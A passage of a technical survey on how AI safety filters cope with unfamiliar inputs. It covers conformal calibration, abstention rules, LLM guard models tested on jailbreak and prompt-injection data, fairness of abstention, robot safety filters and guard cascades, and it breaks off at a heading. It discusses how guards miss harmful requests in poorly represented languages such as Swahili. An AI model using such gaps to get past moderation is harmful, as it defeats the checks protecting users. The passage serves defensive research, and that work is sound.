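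Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. For these settings, with a starting level of 1%, the observed rate after T predictions is within 199/T of the target. Getting within one percentage point could therefore take 19,900 predictions. In their tests on share prices, the method kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level failed to do so for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The true price movement becomes known soon after a forecast, but someone has to check a message to find out whether a guard judged it correctly. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so most of the errors could still fall on Swahili speakers.

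Audited methods address that weakness. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage on average while being wrong for all of the remaining 10%. They train a second model, the auditor, to predict where the first one fails. The auditor's inputs can include the distance from the training data. One version then calibrates separately for inputs that the auditor classifies as reliable and unreliable.

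The protection depends on how well the auditor sorts inputs. For a group that makes up a share g of the inputs, if the auditor sorts a share m of all inputs wrongly, coverage within the group is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × m / g

If the coverage target is 90%, the unreliable group makes up 10% of inputs and 2% of inputs are sorted wrongly, the guaranteed coverage in that group falls to 68%. In a test on tumour images, 10% of them from an unfamiliar hospital, every method met the 90% target overall. On the images where the model was least reliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target, and the audited versions did better. But the auditor had been trained on labelled images that included some from the new hospital. To do the same for a guard, developers would first have to collect labelled Swahili messages.

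### Whether a guarantee can reveal thin data

A conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration data represent the new input, or that someone knows enough about the difference to correct for it. The guarantee cannot verify this assumption. The weighted p-value comes closest to doing so, since the filter can no longer flag Swahili when calibration examples are scarce. But that information comes from the weights, and estimating them already requires a way to tell new inputs from old ones.

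A p-value can still be useful evidence when the score measures novelty. Bates and colleagues use it to test whether an input came from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose a Swahili greeting gets a p-value of 0.01. A filter that reports every message with a p-value that low as unfamiliar has a known false alarm rate on familiar messages. Robot safety filters can calibrate a novelty threshold in the same way.

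The operator can also look at many p-values together. If harmless traffic still resembles the calibration set, its p-values should spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster near 0 suggests that the traffic has changed. Because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set, a standard combined test can give too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, the false alarm rate of one such test is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%, and they provide corrections.

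But a high p-value is not evidence that a message is familiar. In MOOD, the guard with Mahalanobis distance caught only 1.8% of insecure code, so calibrating the same score conformally would have given nearly all the rest ordinary p-values. The guard's own score is even less informative about novelty. If an English guard confidently rates a Swahili request for help with a bomb as safe, the request might get a p-value of 0.6, the same as an English request for a recipe.

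## Abstaining as a third verdict

When a filter's verdict is uncertain, the filter can abstain, but a person or another system must then decide about the message, which takes time or money. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for when to abstain. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states this rule as abstaining when the expected loss from giving a verdict is higher than the loss from abstaining.

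### Chow's rule

Suppose a missed harmful message costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. Suppose also that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that the message is harmful, the expected costs are:

| Action | Cost | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20p | **0.20** | 2.00 | 14.00 |
| Flag | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.90 | **0.30** |
| Review | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 |

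Review has a lower expected loss than passing when p is above 0.025, and a lower expected loss than flagging when p is below 0.5, so the filter should abstain between those values. Without reviewers, it would flag every input with p above 1/21, or about 0.048, so over most of this range review replaces a flag rather than a pass.

If reviewers miss one harmful message in ten, a review has an expected loss of 0.5 + 2p, where p is the probability that the message is harmful. This narrows the range in which review is the best option to values of p between about 0.028 and 0.167. Above that range, blocking the message is better.

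The rule does not need an exact probability, because an error in the estimate matters only if it moves the probability across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for the simpler case where both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, so that the thresholds are c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. In the example above, if the guard estimates 0.10 when the true figure is 0.30, the message goes to review either way.

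### When the probability itself is in doubt

Errors of that kind are likely where training data are sparse. If an English guard gives a Swahili request for help with a bomb a 0.01 probability of harm, Chow's rule calculates an expected loss of 0.2 from passing it and lets it through without review. The rule assumes the 0.01 is accurate, although the guard has no examples to base it on.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and found that this had advantages in classifying remote-sensing images. A guard whose "safe" verdicts are less reliable than its "unsafe" ones could also use a separate threshold for each. But choosing those thresholds requires labelled data, and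 a threshold that suits English messages may not suit Swahili ones.

With a novelty detector, the operator could learn when to disregard the 0.01, but would still need another probability to replace it. The obvious candidate is the share of unfamiliar messages that are harmful. If five of 1,000 Swahili messages are harmful, passing them all costs 100 and reviewing them all costs 500, so Chow's rule favours passing them even though they are unlike the guard's training data. If 50 are harmful, passing them all costs 1,000, so review is better. At these costs, sending every unfamiliar message to review is worthwhile only if more than one in 40 is harmful. An operator could estimate the share by reviewing a random sample.

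The design of the filter also limits what it can abstain on. Hendrickx and colleagues describe three ways to build the component that rejects:

- A **dependent** rejector uses the classifier's output, such as its confidence. It can catch ambiguous inputs, but it is only as good as the confidence measure.
- A **separated** rejector examines the input before the classifier does. Developers typically use it only for novelty, since it has no access to the classifier's doubts.
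- An **integrated** rejector is part of the classifier, which learns to abstain as one more output.

Applying Chow's rule to a guard's own probability gives a dependent rejector, while the distance measures from the earlier sections would give a separated one. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that classical work on abstention rejects likely errors on familiar data, while work on OOD detection looks for inputs that fit none of the known labels, and that the two have mostly been studied separately. The paper proposes handling both kinds of error in one framework.

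### Risk against answered share

The usual way to judge an abstaining filter is to vary its threshold and plot the error rate on the verdicts it still gives, called the risk, against the answered share. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces this curve to work from 2010. To draw it, an evaluator sorts N verdicts from most to least confident and computes, for each k,

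R(k) = wrong verdicts among the k most confident / k

The answered share at that point is k/N. The area under the curve is the average of R(k) over all k, and a smaller area is better.

Suppose a guard gives five verdicts and one is wrong. If the wrong verdict is the least confident, the risk is zero until the last step, where it is 0.2, and the area is 0.04. If it is the most confident, the risks are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, and the area is 0.46. Ordering the verdicts randomly gives an average area equal to the error rate, 0.2.

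The area reflects both a guard's accuracy and the quality of its confidence scores, so a guard with fewer errors gets a lower area even if its confidence is useless. Researchers sometimes correct for this by subtracting the best possible area for a given number of errors, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports that the result still depends on overall accuracy. The paper also argues that risks at different thresholds should not be averaged. An operator who has to pick one threshold will learn more from the curve at that threshold than from the area.

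In Hu's tests, OLMo 2 was the best calibrated of the ranked general models, but when it answered only the half of the items it was most confident about, 24.7% of those answers were wrong. Gemma 2 (9B) was worse calibrated, yet abstaining on half the items cut its error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared the curves of real classifiers with that of an ideal one, which abstains on all its errors before any correct answers. The gap widened as the inputs became less like the training data, both in a small artificial example and on cancer images from a new hospital system. Here too, temperature scaling did not close the gap. The paper recommends combining abstention with a better ranking or a detector for shifts in the data.

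### A second model that predicts the guard's mistakes

Many commercial guards return only a verdict, so customers have no confidence scores to rank. Privacy promises may also prevent staff from reading the messages. *CorrectGuard*, published by Microsoft researchers in October 2026, deals with both problems by training an outside model to predict whether the guard's verdict is right, given the message and the verdict.

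The researchers tested this on three open guards and 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read) and ordinary prompts. For each dataset, they built the outside model from the other twelve and tested it on that one. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The last column shows how often the best outside model correctly predicted whether the guard was right.

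| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Best outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 59% | 10% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 46% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 69% | 49% | 6% | 83% |

The figures in the last column come from GPT-5.4, a general language model from OpenAI, whose prompt included ten solved examples. It answered only "correct" or "incorrect", so it could not rank the verdicts. The ranking came from smaller models that give a probability: three fine-tuned language models and small networks that take an embedding of the message as input.

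Without ranking, the area under the risk curve was between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on the guard. The best outside model for each guard lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.22. If the operator tolerates errors in 15% of the verdicts the system keeps, the system can keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of all verdicts. If the operator tolerates only 10%, the system can keep between 23.8% and 36.1%.

This is a clear improvement, but it requires many abstentions. Of 1,000 verdicts, a system at the lower end of the 15% setting would answer 375, get about 56 of them wrong and pass the other 625 on to someone else. These shares may not apply to a company's own messages, because the test data contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. The researchers also used the correct labels to find the threshold for the 15% setting, whereas a company would have to set its threshold in advance.

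The outside models' probabilities were also badly calibrated on the datasets left out, with an average error of at least 20 points. That rules out using them directly in Chow's rule, which in the example above requires distinguishing a 2% chance of harm from a 3% chance. *CorrectGuard* recommends using its scores only for ranking and abstention.

The source of the improvement is less clear. With two labels, a "safe" verdict is wrong exactly when the message is harmful, so predicting the guard's mistakes takes the same knowledge as judging the message. Reversing every Granite verdict that GPT-5.4 called incorrect would produce a guard with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4 may be a better judge of attacks than a guard with two billion parameters, and its advantage was smaller over the two stronger guards. The paper's comparison with trusting every verdict does not settle whether this explains the improvement.

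An outside model can also lack relevant training examples. With Qwen3Guard, the three versions of the GPT-5.4 prompt beat trusting the guard on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, and several outside models shared some failures. If neither the guard nor the outside model learned from examples of harmful Swahili, they could agree on a wrong verdict.

### What abstention selects

Operators may hope that an abstaining model will set aside the inputs least like its training data. Chemistry is a good place to test this because chemists have standard measures of how similar two molecules are. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) trained one model to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat and another to predict whether it crosses from the blood into the brain. Every test molecule had a core structure that occurred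 only once in the data.

Each test molecule's novelty was one minus its similarity to the closest training molecule. Its label spread was the variance of the known labels among the ten training molecules most similar to it. The first model abstained where its predicted range was widest, and the second abstained mostly where three versions of it disagreed. The table shows rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

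| Correlation | Dissolves in fat | Enters the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention score and label spread | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Abstention score and novelty | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Abstention score and label spread, holding novelty fixed | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Abstention score and novelty, holding label spread fixed | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Actual error and label spread | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Actual error and novelty | 0.22 | 0.04 |

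Both models abstained mainly where similar training molecules had conflicting labels. Once Srivastava and Kassetty accounted for these conflicts, novelty had almost no relation to the score. When the models abstained on a tenth of the molecules, those with high label spread were 1.7 times as common among the abstentions as under random abstention for one model, and 2.6 times for the other. The most novel molecules were only about 1.3 times as common.

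It made sense for the brain model's abstentions to follow label spread, because its errors did too. The other model's errors were more closely related to novelty, so its abstentions depended too little on novelty.

Label spread can reflect real differences between similar molecules as well as measurement noise. It also tends to be higher for novel molecules, whose nearest neighbours are less similar to them, so the study cannot completely separate label spread from novelty.

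The mechanism probably applies to guards better than the numbers do. If a guard's training data contain similar posts with conflicting labels, training pushes its probabilities for such posts towards the middle. Ordinary training has no comparable effect on messages that resemble nothing in the data. A guard that abstains on middling probabilities should therefore abstain more readily on satire and reclaimed slurs than on unfamiliar input such as Swahili. This fits the finding in *UniGuard* that a guard can be most confident and most wrong when the format changes.

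However, the chemistry models were decision trees, which may represent distance from the training data poorly. Srivastava and Kassetty warn that neural networks could behave differently. A guard also starts from a language model trained on far more than the safety data.

Even a signal for disputed content may stop working on different data. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* tried to predict annotators' disagreement from the spread among a model's ratings of a comment's separate attributes. On comments from a different platform, labelled for hate speech instead of toxicity, the model still separated harmful comments from harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the AUROC of its disagreement signal fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. The paper explains the drop by the change from toxicity to hate speech, since the attributes no longer matched what annotators disagreed about.

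### A label for disputed content

Some guards have a third label that looks like abstention but means something different. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies messages as "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application's policy.

The team built the label in four steps:

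1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half it had not trained on.
4. Where the strict and loose models gave conflicting answers, the example became "controversial".

The operator chooses how to treat these messages. Strict mode counts them as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. With the largest version of the guard, loose mode raised F1 on OpenAI's moderation data from 68.8 to 81.3, but lowered it on the Aegis benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0. The two benchmarks evidently use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The third label is useful because it lets an operator adjust the guard's threshold without retraining it, a benefit that has little to do with missing data.

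The guard learns the label "controversial" from examples, as it learns the other two, so it should apply that label to messages that resemble disputed training messages. A harmful request in a poorly represented language could still be labeled "safe". The risk is realistic because the guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects, but all languages outside the thirteen most common together make up less than 6% of its training examples.

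*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, so they drew the line differently on the same evidence. One of the study's models, which predicted each annotator's label separately, was suitably uncertain about these posts but no more accurate. Abstaining makes sense here, as it does for a Swahili message, but the two cases need different reviewers, so the filter should report why it abstained. Even a system designed to route doubtful posts may look only for disagreement among annotators. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), for example, counts a post as one to escalate if it is in the quarter on which annotators disagreed most.

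### Who bears the cost of abstention

Abstention can improve average accuracy while making a filter worse for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets where models tend to learn a misleading cue. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Treated patients often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

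Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The results for the worst-served group were much poorer:

- In photos of celebrities, accuracy for that group fell as the model abstained more.
- On online comments labelled for toxicity, with groups defined by whether a comment mentioned Christianity, it rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others. The two medical and bird-photo datasets showed the same mixed pattern.
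- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of the items, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues define the margin of a verdict as its confidence, with a plus sign if the verdict is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the log-odds, so a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Abstaining when confidence is below a threshold removes the verdicts with margins near zero, both right and wrong.

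Suppose the margins for English and Swahili messages follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for English and −0.5 for Swahili. If the guard abstains below a confidence of 1, its accuracy on English rises from 93% to 99%. Its accuracy on Swahili falls from 31% to 18%, because most of the remaining verdicts are confident mistakes. If 98% of the messages are in English, overall accuracy rises from 92% to 98%, and the operator sees only an improvement. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise.

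The best remedy they found was to train the model to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-served group on every dataset. This training requires each example to be labeled by group, so it cannot help a group that nobody has identified.

Later work mostly supports the warning. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention lowered the error rate but did not equalize predictions across demographic groups. In one comparison, methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures reported. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models are often most uncertain about under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. None of this evidence comes from current guard models, and Hu's benchmark does not break down results by group or dialect.

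Swahili speakers could face either problem, depending on how the filter decides to abstain. If it relies on the guard's confidence, they may receive confident wrong verdicts that never reach a reviewer. If it relies on a novelty detector, nearly all their messages may wait for review, as the 98.4% false alarm rate in MOOD suggests. An operator could also misuse abstention to turn people away. The doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can deliberately make a model appear uncertain.

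*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model that abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup, regardless of the model's confidence. Ten thousand similar cases with an even mix of outcomes could provide that evidence, but three cases could not. The rule avoids penalising a group for being small, but for the same reason it would not make a guard trained on almost no Swahili examples abstain on Swahili messages.

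## Robot safety filters that avoid unfamiliar states

When a guard model abstains, someone else has to judge the message. A robot arm about to topple a tower cannot wait for that judgment, so its filter replaces the action. A robot filter can therefore use a sign that its training data is sparse without reporting it to anyone.

### How the filter looks ahead

Seo and colleagues build on the world-model filters introduced in the first section, which work with a compact state z instead of raw camera images. A learned failure score ℓ(z) is positive while things are safe and negative once the robot has failed. The value of a state is

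V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) )

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after an action. The maximum assumes that the robot takes its best available action, and the minimum picks out the worst moment along the way. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a standing Jenga tower has a failure score of 0.8. Pulling a block leads to a state valued at −0.3, and backing off leads to one valued at 0.5. The current state has a value of 0.5, so it is still safe. If the policy in control proposes pulling, the filter backs the arm off instead, because −0.3 is below a small margin such as 0.05.

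The value function learns from futures that the world model predicts, so it inherits the world model's errors. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which the car never enters in the training data. For a drive into that area, the world model wrongly predicts that the car jumps to a safe spot elsewhere, so the value function scores the drive as safe.

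The maximum in the formula makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the arm could also jerk the block sideways, which no training run contains. The true value is −0.6, but the world model predicts a standing tower with a value of 0.7. The maximum becomes 0.7, so the filter overrates the current state and would also choose the jerk as its fallback. Seo and colleagues saw this happen in simulation, where an ordinary latent filter raised the failure rate of one policy trained by imitation from 44% to 51% on a block task.

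### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Their own filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of small networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. It measures their disagreement in essentially the same way as for the ensembles of guards described earlier, so randomness that all the networks predict does not count as disagreement.

The detector's input has to include the action because the car that jumps lands in an ordinary place. In a test where the training data included no states in the danger zone, a density detector that used only the predicted state had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 77%. Including the action raised it to 92%, and the ensemble reached 94%.

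UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal calibration. Consecutive steps of a run depend on each other, so the researchers calibrate on whole runs. For Jenga, they used 30 runs, found the disagreement level that 90% of the steps in each run stayed below, and set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. A new familiar run then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold on at least 90% of its steps. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but does not cover unfamiliar ones.

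Finally, UNISafe makes the uncertainty part of the state and changes the failure score to

min( ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) )

where u is the disagreement, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. If κ and ε are both 1 and the sideways jerk has a disagreement of 1.4, its score falls from 0.7 to −0.4. The value function uses the new score, so a state from which every action leads somewhere unfamiliar also gets a negative value. The robot can turn back several steps before it reaches the unfamiliar state.

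In the main simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row uses a simpler disagreement measure that does not separate ignorance from randomness.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
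| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it replaced more than a third of the actions. The simpler measure prevented slightly more failures but left far more attempts unfinished.

The researchers also tested a real Franka arm on Jenga by replaying 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary filter, even though the ordinary filter had a stricter margin. A replay does not adapt when the filter intervenes, so this test doesn't show whether the arm could still have finished the game.

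The best evidence that too little data caused the errors comes from a version of the car task in which only the amount of training data changed. With 1,000 safe expert runs and no random ones, the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe's was 84%. After the researchers added 500 random runs, some of which ended in failure, both reached 97%. Because the task was equally hard each time, this supports the first premise more directly than most comparisons between guard models do.

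### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

An ensemble detects unfamiliar states by the disagreement among its networks, so it misses states where they all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a car simulation, and the zone made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned the training speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

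Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the world model's predicted state with the state inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then decides whether to intervene based on the lowest-value state in that region. If the predicted state has a value of 0.40 but the region contains one with a value of 0.05, a filter with a margin of 0.15 switches to the fallback. When predictions are accurate, the region shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

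The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference. This method needs constant feedback, which a robot gets from the next camera image but which is hard to get for a guard model.

However, the formal guarantee on the error is weak. With the settings used on the real arm, it gives a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 45% of steps plus 17 additional steps. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal claim no formal guarantee of safety, and a step may still be unsafe even when its error is within the radius.

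Their experiments compare this approach with UNISafe's rule that every unfamiliar state is unsafe. In simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and repeatedly triggered the fallback, which left the arm stalled. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than every other filter except UNISafe. Without these disturbances, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures.

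On a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the researchers replayed runs under three conditions, 480 runs in all:

- With familiar throws, every filter rescued many runs that would otherwise have failed.
- With a sudden, forceful throw, the adaptive filter and UNISafe both rescued many, and the other two rescued few.
- With camera images ten steps old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the adaptive one.

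Old images look normal, which may be why UNISafe reacted too little to them. As in Jenga, the replays could not show stalling, so they made UNISafe look better than the simulation did.

Which filter is better depends on how bad it is to leave a task unfinished. UNISafe's caution under changed conditions is worthwhile if a failure would break something valuable and a stalled arm only wastes time. The adaptive filter can react only after it detects an error, which may be too late if the first mistake does the damage. The two signals detect different problems, and a robot could use both.

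Some errors escape both because the robot's sensors do not record what matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one compressed representation, and concludes that the filter must then treat them alike. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. With only an ordinary camera, which cannot measure temperature, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

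In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. After the researchers calibrated the filter to limit spills, the camera-only version let the arm pour from an empty bottle in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for a version with a touch sensor. More runs with the same camera would not reveal what is in the bottle, so the filter lacks information it needs, as does a guard that cannot tell who is using a slur.

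### Abstaining when every candidate looks bad

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To make these policies more reliable, developers often have the robot sample several candidate actions and execute the one a scoring model ranks highest. If all the candidates are dangerous, the robot executes the least bad one.

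Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, let the robot reject all of its candidate actions. They train a small network to predict whether the chosen action will break a safety rule, and the robot abstains if the predicted risk is above a conformal threshold. In their simulated kitchen tasks, nearly all violations involved pressing too hard. They had to set the force limit separately for each object, because a single limit of 50 newtons would have counted 92% of expert demonstrations with butter as violations.

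With eight candidates per decision, abstaining on 20% of decisions lowered the violation rate among executed actions from 8.6% to 3.1%. The reported success rate rose from 68% to 71%. Abstaining completes no task, so the 71% is presumably a share of executed decisions only, and successes would make up about 57% of all decisions.

Disagreement among the eight candidate actions was useless as a warning of violations. The researchers made the candidates by adding random noise to one action, and disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with violations. When they sampled the candidates from the policy instead, disagreement gave some information about safety, though less than the trained predictor did. In an ensemble like UNISafe's, the disagreement is between separately trained networks.

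*BOKBO*'s main theorem states that at most 5% of executed actions will be violations. However, the threshold rule only limits executed violations as a share of all calibration decisions, including those on which the robot abstained. If the robot executes 80% of decisions, a 5% limit on that share allows up to 6.25% of executed actions to be violations. If it executes only 10%, up to half of them can be. The proof therefore does not establish the theorem's stronger bound. In the experiments, the violation rate among executed actions stayed within 5% on 86% of random splits of the data, which is encouraging but does not guarantee the bound.

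The bound also requires new decisions to be exchangeable with the calibration decisions, so the policy and the range of noise must stay the same. When the researchers raised the noise from the calibrated maximum of 0.20 to 0.25, the violation rate was 8.7%, about the same as with no abstention. When they left the ketchup task out of the predictor's training, the violation rate on that task was 9.4%. The predictor detects familiar kinds of danger, so it is least reliable on new tasks, where a warning about limited training data would help most.

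In an appendix about future work on real robots, Singh and colleagues write only that a fallback policy takes over after the robot abstains. They did not build or test one. The 3.1% therefore covers only the actions the robot executed, not what would happen in the other 20% of cases.

### Whether a safe fallback exists

UNISafe shows that a safety filter can benefit from detecting situations its training data barely covers, even without anyone to interpret the warning. When a guard model detects that a Swahili message is unlike its training data, it still has to refuse the message, allow it or refer it elsewhere, and none of these is reliably right. A robot arm playing Jenga can usually back away from an unfamiliar action, whether or not that action would have toppled the tower, because an unnecessary retreat only wastes time.

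This advantage depends on the fallback being safe in the robot's current state. UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state. If even the fallback action produces too much disagreement, an extended version halts and asks for human help. In one demonstration, the arm continued when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from training. Once the robot halts, someone must respond to its request, and staying still must be safe while it waits.

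A fallback that is safe for one car can fail when hundreds use it at once. Waymo's robotaxis ran into this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. In an explanation quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for a remote "confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger from hundreds of frozen cars in an earthquake, flood or fire.

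A fallback can also fail because the filter chose it under the wrong assumptions about physics. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tested filters on a robot with tape covering its spatula, which changed the spatula's surface. An ordinary latent filter sometimes intervened too late or chose a fallback that was safe only under normal conditions. A filter trained against a range of plausible outcomes did better.

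The hardest test is a robot that is dangerous to stop. An operator can make a fixed industrial arm safe by cutting its power, but a walking humanoid without power falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on its control policy continuing to work. They find no certified way for such a robot to make an emergency stop. ISO, the international standards body, lists its safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots as a committee draft.

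Whether a humanoid has a safe fallback therefore depends on its current state. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a stop begun now would end in a stable stance without a fall or collision. The training labels come from simulated stops begun in many states, with extra samples near the boundary between success and failure. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the robot stops while it still can. This follows the same principle as UNISafe, which turns back before reaching an unfamiliar state.

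Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, add a second fallback. When someone presses the emergency stop, two networks estimate whether the robot can still stop upright. If both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to stop. Otherwise it damps its joints to soften its fall.

The researchers trained the system on walking and running, then started a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid from 179,650 poses taken from other human movements. The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of these unfamiliar starts. The networks' ability to recognise stops that will fail is less certain. The paper's headline error rate of 3.9% comes from starts in the training distribution, where the networks wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure. In a comparison on the unfamiliar starts, they approved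 18.5% of the failures even when both networks had to agree.

On the real robot, the researchers triggered stops at the riskiest moment of several movements, 30 times each. The robot failed to stop one to three times on each of the three easiest movements and 28 times on the hardest. For the hardest movement, the alternative to a failed stop is a damped fall, which limits the harm but isn't safe. Long and colleagues add that continuing briefly might sometimes return the robot to a state from which it can stop, which their system doesn't account for.

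The check on the fallback is also a learned filter, so it too can make mistakes where training data is sparse. Long and colleagues trained one version on walking and running and another on robots imitating recorded human motions, then tested both on walking and running. They set each threshold to approve 95% of the stops that would succeed. The probability network trained on walking and running approved 6% of the stops that would fail, compared with 48% for the one trained on imitation.

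## Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A guard model that is uncertain about a message can pass it to another judge, and the fastest one available is usually a larger model. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a small guard checks every input and sends the uncertain ones to a larger guard, whose verdict normally replaces the first.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose the small guard costs 1 per input, the large one costs 20, and the small one escalates 10% of inputs. The average cost is

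1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3

compared with 20 for running the large guard on everything. An escalated input costs 21, because both guards judge it, and its sender waits longer. The cascade stops saving money once it escalates more than 95% of inputs.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested this design with 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. The guards' calibration errors ranged from 6 to 28 points, and standard corrections such as temperature scaling brought them below 2.5 points in most cases. After calibration, a cascade from a two-billion-parameter guard to an eight-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, the small guard costs a quarter as much as the large one, so a 55% saving means the cascade escalated about 20% of inputs.

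The first stage can cost even less if it is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations the chat model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built this way, which Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests with low probe scores pass, those with high scores count as attacks, and the rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to classify them. The cascade had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

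### Escalating where the larger model would help

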